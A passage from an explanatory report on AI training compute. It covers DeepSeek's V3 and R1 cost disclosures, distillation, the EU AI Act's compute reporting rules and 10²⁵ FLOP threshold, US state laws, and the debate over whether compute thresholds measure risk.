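The rental price also doesn't show how much money it takes to own a cluster. Zhao and colleagues put the cost of a network like DeepSeek's at about $4,390 per connection. With one connection per GPU, the network for 2,048 GPUs would cost about $9 million, excluding the GPUs themselves, which is more than the published cost of the entire training run. A company can spread this cost over several years and many models, but it needs the money upfront.

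The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total spending comes from *DeepSeek Debates*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. They put the capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They believed it had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. NBC New York and other outlets repeated the hardware figure.

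These numbers rest on the firm's analysis of chip supply, not on DeepSeek's accounts, and are much harder for outsiders to check than those for the training run. They also cover more than V3's training. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and the two used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. It would be wrong to treat $1.6 billion as the cost of V3, or $5.576 million as the cost of the company. If 50,000 chips ran for a year, V3's training would account for about 0.6% of their hours.

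### The $294,000 figure for R1

R1's original paper, from January 2025, gave no training cost. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left it out to hide how many GPUs it had. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), and its supplement included the cost:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
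|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an earlier version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1, which matches the table. The supplement also describes R1's 80 hours as "about 4 days". Four full days would be 96 hours and would raise the total cost to about $310,000, so the total is only approximate. DeepSeek used four times as many chips for V3, so the reported number does not support the suspicion that R1 needed a huge hidden cluster.

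The largest omission is the cost of training V3's base model, from which R1 started. Including it brings the total to about $5.9 million, 20 times the published figure. The table also leaves out preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100 chips. The supplement mentions these experiments but doesn't give their hours.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the $294,000 was in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* repeated the earlier mistake. It gave $294,000 as the cost "all told" and contrasted it with a forecast by Anthropic's CEO that building a new model could one day cost $100 billion. This compares the cost of the last few days of one model's training with the full cost of building a future one.

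The disclosure did correct an outside estimate. In early 2025, Epoch AI put the cost of R1's additional training at about $1 million. Its estimate included 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. In the disclosed 101,000 GPU-hours, the chips could have performed at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at their 16-bit peak. Even at their 8-bit peak, they would have needed 85% utilisation to reach Epoch's figure, so the estimate was almost certainly too high. Epoch had assumed that the model wrote 65,536 answers per training step and called this its biggest uncertainty. According to the supplement, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained in a similar way wrote 512 per step.

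### Compute hidden in another model's answers

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. DeepSeek used it for V3, whose fine-tuning data included solutions to maths, programming and logic problems that drew on an internal version of R1. In a test on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, this kind of data raised the score on a maths benchmark from 74.6% to 83.2%. V3 therefore benefited from R1's training, but the 5,000 GPU hours listed for V3's post-training are far too few to include R1's training.

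For V3 the omission is probably minor, since the published version of R1 took 147,000 hours, about 5% of V3's total. It can be enormous for a small model. DeepSeek also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1's predecessors in the training process. If the examples averaged 8,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed, two passes through them would take

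6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6.4 × 10⁹) × 2 ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

V3's pretraining, which made those examples possible, took about 6,000 times as much. A reader who saw only the smaller number would greatly underestimate the compute needed to develop such abilities from scratch.

It would be more useful for developers to name the teacher model and state how many tokens it generated than to add its full training compute to every student's total. One teacher can have thousands of students, so the same compute could be counted thousands of times. The totals for V3 and R1 would also include each other, because R1 was a teacher for V3 but started from V3's base model.

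Developers may not always know these details. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately include synthetic data in V3's pretraining, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Distillation has since become a diplomatic dispute. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, and people familiar with the matter disagreed about how much it had helped Chinese models catch up (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters, 2026).

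### The risks and benefits for DeepSeek

DeepSeek's experience gives other companies a reason to be wary of publishing similar figures. People can misread an accurate but narrow number even when the same paragraph states what it excludes, and critics may then blame the company for the misunderstanding.

The figures also became part of the argument over US export controls. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites V3 as evidence that controls can't completely stop a country from developing near-frontier models, but notes that some people doubted the training figures. Whether people believe the figures may therefore affect which controls they want and whether they suspect DeepSeek of hiding banned chips. US officials had already suspected the company of having unauthorised H100s, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. After the *Nature* paper named the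 H800 and the A100, NVIDIA confirmed that the H800s had arrived before export restrictions took effect.

However, because DeepSeek had published the GPU hours, chip type, number format, token count and number of active parameters, Epoch AI could show within weeks that the accusation of underreporting was implausible. The $6 million figure would have been much harder to defend without those details.

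Publication doesn't prevent every error. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests automated fact-checking, includes a claim that V3 took "2,788M" GPU-hours. The AI checker correctly flagged this figure as a thousand times too high, but it wrongly labeled the $5.6 million cost a community estimate missing from DeepSeek's paper. The human reviewers marked its answer as right.

DeepSeek could have reduced the confusion by stating in the abstract what the cost figure excluded and by giving even a rough total for development compute. Omitting the dollar figure would have helped less, because journalists could have calculated it by multiplying the reported GPU-hours by a rental price of $2 per hour.

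### What DeepSeek has disclosed since

DeepSeek published less information about hardware for its next major model. The introduction and the account of pretraining in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give parameter and token counts for two models, but no GPU-hours, chip type or cost. DeepSeek doesn't explain the change. The reaction to V3 may have played a part, though the company published R1's cost afterwards.

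Outsiders can still estimate the number of training operations. The smaller model, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a quarter less than V3, yet V4-Flash's base model beats the base model of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. Readers can see signs of algorithmic progress in this comparison, but without the GPU-hours they can't calculate utilisation or check the token count against the hardware.

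The larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just below 10²⁵ FLOP, and it leaves out attention and post-training. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as maths and programming and then distilled them into the final one, so the total could well exceed 10²⁵, depending on whether the specialists are counted.

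## The EU AI Act: reporting compute to a regulator

DeepSeek's published details imply that pretraining V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether the full training total is above or below 10²⁵ FLOP matters under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act requires the companies behind large models to calculate their training compute. They generally have to give the figure to a regulator on request, and above 10²⁵ FLOP they have to report it unprompted, but they don't have to make it public.

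### What developers must document and report

The Act's compute rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Because that definition leaves much open to interpretation, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding on companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

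At 40% utilisation, 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 H100-hours, or $140,000 at $2 per hour, so the rule applies well beyond the largest companies. When the guidelines appeared, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

Anyone who develops such a model and offers it in the EU, whether paid or free, is a "provider" and must keep technical documentation. Annex XI of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires this documentation to include the computational resources used for training, the training time and the energy consumption.

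The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Its provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it.

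A company may have to notify the European Commission months before its model exists. Companies reserve their chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining begins. If the estimate is below 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the company must keep tracking its compute even after release, because any further training it does counts towards the same model. A company can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof and must meet the obligations in the meantime.

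Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty, provided they publish the parameters and don't charge for the model. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, so training an open model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can oblige its developer to supply the documentation.

### Who sees the figure

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a straightforward way to show that they comply, and Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, introduce its chapter on transparency. Bommasani also helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The chapter's *Model Documentation Form* gives different readers different amounts of detail:

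| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and days per type of chip | A range | Nothing |
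| Energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

Even the AI Office receives the form only when it asks. It must state a legal basis and a purpose, and can request only the items it strictly needs. Article 53 of the Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, makes everything obtained this way confidential.

The form lets the AI Office check the figures against each other, because it covers both FLOP and chip-days. Its sample entries are 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 400,000 days on A100s and 200,000 days on H100s. At peak speed, those chips could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so the implied utilisation is 86%, far above what large training runs achieve. The entries only illustrate the format and aren't meant to describe one model, but if a company submitted numbers like these, the AI Office would have good reason to question them.

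The public sees none of the compute information reported to the regulator. The summary that providers must publish covers training content, not compute. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, under the paragraph quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. A model's presence on the list would suggest that its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but not whether it took 1.1 × 10²⁵ or 9 × 10²⁶. The Commission can also list models trained with less compute, so a listed model may not have passed the 10²⁵ threshold.

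### What counts towards the total

Recital 111 of the Act says that the total covers everything intended to improve a model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and gives examples:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the parameters | Testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
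| Writing private synthetic data, including discarded answers | Writing synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training an existing model whose parameters went into the new one | Training a "parent" model that the new one learned from through distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

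The EU's counting rules resolve several of the disagreements that make published compute figures hard to compare. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts toward the total, because the developer had to generate them all to find the best ones. The same reasoning presumably covers the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning.

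Some of the exclusions are harder to defend. A company can reduce its compute total by publishing its synthetic data, even though publication doesn't change what the model learned from it. The Commission's reason is that other developers may not be able to tell such data from the rest of the public web, but that reason doesn't apply to the company that generated it.

The distillation rule avoids counting one teacher thousands of times, but it also lets a model inherit expensive abilities cheaply. Take the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples. On the earlier assumption of 8,000 tokens each, a teacher with 37 billion active parameters would need about 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write them:

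2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (800,000 × 8,000) ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁰

If the examples stayed private, this would nearly double the 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP used for fine-tuning. The 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pretrain the teacher's base model would still not count.

Compute used to generate synthetic data counts only toward the upper threshold. For the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, providers count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

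### Methods and permitted error

Providers may use either of the usual methods, counting operations or estimating them from the hardware. All operations count equally, whatever the number format. The guidelines include the 6ND rule but define N as the total number of parameters, so they limit the rule to dense models.

An estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. This margin is wide enough to allow for some real mistakes. For example, if a company reads its total from chip counters and forgets to subtract the calculations it repeated to save memory, it would report about 8N operations per token instead of 6N. The error is a quarter of the reported figure, so the report would still be acceptable.

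Under the same tolerance, a company that used 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold, could report 7.7 × 10²⁴. The Commission allows this partly because companies have to estimate compute before training is complete, and it requires them to document their assumptions. A tighter margin for the final figure would have been reasonable, since by then the company has its own logs.

### A model near the threshold

Whether a model reaches the threshold can depend on the counting rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining total is 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP short of the threshold, a gap of 3.1%, and at least two other sources of compute could make up the difference.

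The first is attention, which 6ND leaves out and which added about 9% for Llama 3.1 405B. Adding about 3% would take V4-Pro over the threshold, though some attention designs need far fewer operations.

Later training is the other. Writing a token and training on it takes 8 operations per active parameter, of which V4-Pro has 49 billion, so closing the gap would take

3.0 × 10²³ ÷ (8 × 49 × 10⁹) ≈ 760 billion tokens

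At 20,000 tokens per attempt, that is 38 million attempts. Reflection's Beam made more than 100 million.

The compute used to train DeepSeek's specialist models wouldn't count towards V4-Pro's total, since they are parent models, but the compute spent generating any private text for the final model's training would. Because V4-Pro's other compute is already close to 10²⁵ FLOP, its total very probably exceeds that threshold under the Commission's rules.

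DeepSeek could still produce an estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ and point out that it lies within the 30% margin. That would be a weak defence, because providers must also notify the Commission when they can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold, and a company that plans to use 97% of that amount for pretraining can foresee it. If V4-Pro's licence qualifies for the open-source exemption, DeepSeek would have to document the model's compute for the AI Office only if the model crosses the threshold.

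### When someone else modifies a model

A company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or enough to fine-tune the model on 5.2 trillion tokens. Few companies modify models on that scale, and the European Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

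Companies can apply this rule only if they know or can estimate how much compute the original model took. Otherwise, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which makes it 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If Meta had published nothing about the training of its 405B model, another company might have become a provider after training it further on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 5.2 trillion. For an original that took 10²⁶ FLOP, withholding the figure would lower the limit tenfold.

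Yet the documentation form doesn't give these companies the compute figure or the amount of training data, which they could have used to estimate it. This looks like an oversight that one extra tick in the form would fix, though developers who consider the compute figure a trade secret would object.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

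The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect just before enforcement began, three days after its publication on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but the threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP in the amended text that Eduverse reproduces.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk and to have drafted their documentation. Companies can't do that check without calculating their training compute, so the requests should have led any provider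 that had put off the calculation to do it.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36, barely more than the 33 models that Epoch AI had listed above 10²⁵ FLOP a year earlier. Checking compute is only a small part of the job. A Joint Research Centre report, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discusses how hard it is to verify the training runs that companies declare and to detect those they don't.

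The number of models above the threshold will keep growing unless the Commission raises the threshold, which it can do without new legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and gave energy reporting a lower priority. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

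### Rules in the United States

American rules mostly set the line ten times higher, and they rely less on reporting the figure itself.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Published safety information and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
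| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar duties to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

President Biden's executive order also had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

California, like the EU, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's compute total. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but doesn't require any developer to publish the total. From the report that SB 53 requires for a new frontier model, readers can infer only that the model took more than 10²⁶ operations.

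By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A regulator with those powers could presumably obtain compute figures even without a separate duty to report them.

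### The dispute over compute thresholds

All these laws are based on the assumption that training compute is a useful indicator of risk. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so rules that rely on a fixed compute threshold are likely to miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones. Better data and training methods let small models outperform larger ones. Developers can also improve a model's answers by having it compute for longer when someone uses it, which adds nothing to its training compute.

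One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that did worse on standard tests than much smaller later models such as Llama 3 8B. The difference in size slightly exaggerates the point, because Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama but was trained on about a quarter as much text. By the 6ND rule, it took only about five times as much compute. Still, Falcon used more compute and did worse, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use compute as a measure of danger.

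DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in ability, but the two models probably fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI listed o1 as probably above it, while R1's training compute is well below it, even including its base model.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the case for thresholds two months before Hooker's essay, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and shouldn't determine by itself which safety measures a company must take. They want regulators to use it as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Compute suits this because it correlates with capabilities and, unlike test results for the finished model, is easy to obtain and available before training starts.

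Much of the disagreement depends on what a company must do once its model exceeds the compute threshold. If the company only has to notify the regulator, including a harmless model by mistake adds very little burden. The EU also requires a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to evaluate and secure it, unless the Commission accepts that the model is an exception. Most of these duties are ways of finding out how risky the model is, which fits Heim and Koessler's proposal reasonably well, but they are expensive enough that Hooker's complaint about burdening harmless models has some merit.

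Missed models are the bigger problem for a filter. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it first has to notice the model, and by then people may have downloaded it. Anyone could download R1 on the day DeepSeek released it. A compute filter therefore works much less well for efficiently trained open models than for closed ones, which a company can still change after release.

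People who agree that the threshold is out of date can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for image classifiers. After three years, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A regulator worried about a fixed danger, such as help with making a weapon, would have to keep lowering the threshold. But one interested in the most advanced models would have to raise it, since Epoch's compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra is already 94 times the current threshold.

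The Act's definition of systemic risk suggests raising the compute threshold, because it compares models with the most advanced ones. The European Commission says explicitly that the definition does not refer to a fixed level of capability. Hooker would prefer a threshold that changes as new models are released, combined with other measures of risk. The Act's recital, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, likewise calls for adjusting the threshold over time and adding tests of capability.

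Raising the compute threshold too far risks excluding some of the most capable models, as the American laws show. Anthropic says its frontier models, which are among the strongest in the world, have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. California's definition of a frontier model therefore doesn't cover most of them.

Compute is probably still the best first filter, because nobody has proposed another measure that a company can calculate before it builds the model. The evidence supports using compute to decide which companies to question, but it gives much weaker support for assuming that a model below the threshold is safe.

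### Does a confidential figure do the job?

*Please Report Your Compute* gave regulation as one reason to publish training compute. For day-to-day supervision, a confidential report is mostly enough and in some ways better. Companies that publish nothing about their training compute, as OpenAI did according to the 2025 transparency index, still have to give the AI Office a figure to two significant digits and explain how they calculated it. They can add chip-days and data sizes without revealing them to rivals. The AI Office could also ask developers to settle the status of the 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't confidently place below 10²⁵ FLOP.

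Confidential reporting is less useful to people writing the rules. To choose the 10²³ threshold, the European Commission estimated the compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters, using details such as token counts and GPU-hours. For two of them, it had only GPU-hours and chip types, so it had to assume 50% utilisation. Despite its legal powers, the Commission started from the same kind of incomplete disclosure that Epoch AI uses. Legislators in California or Delhi who want to know how many models a new threshold would cover still depend on such disclosure, because they can't see the AI Office's files.

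Outsiders also can't check whether the AI Office is doing its work. If a company leaves a model out of its notifications, researchers might notice if the model's training compute has been published. Otherwise they can only estimate the compute, and they could be wrong by a factor of three or more. This matters more for a small office that regulates some of the world's richest companies than for a large, well-established regulator.

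The Commission could fix much of this by including the order of magnitude of each model's training compute in its public list. National authorities already receive that information. Publishing it would distinguish models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP from those trained with around 10²⁶, which is enough to plan a threshold, and competitors would learn very little that they couldn't get from Epoch AI's estimates.

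Scientists would gain much less from such a list, because most of their questions need finer figures. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can hide a threefold gain in efficiency, so the list would be of little use for measuring algorithmic progress or judging whether a new method beat its baseline fairly. The AI Office will hold figures precise enough for some of this, at least for the companies it asks, but the documentation rules don't give researchers access to them.

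The Act also doesn't cover most research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the exemption for models developed solely for scientific research. Even without this exemption, few academic projects would use enough compute to be covered. A month on four A100s, a typical set-up for a language-processing paper, comes to roughly 1/77 of the lower threshold at 40% utilisation. The Act therefore doesn't help a student who wants to know whether they can afford to run a published experiment.

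The Act also does not cover the compute that companies use for research before the final training run. The Commission excludes failed experiments and exploratory work from the total because they improve a model only through what people learn from them. This exclusion is sensible for judging how capable one model is, but it means the AI Office could have every provider's figure and still not know how much compute it takes to develop a leading model. A university or government would need to know that before trying to build one.
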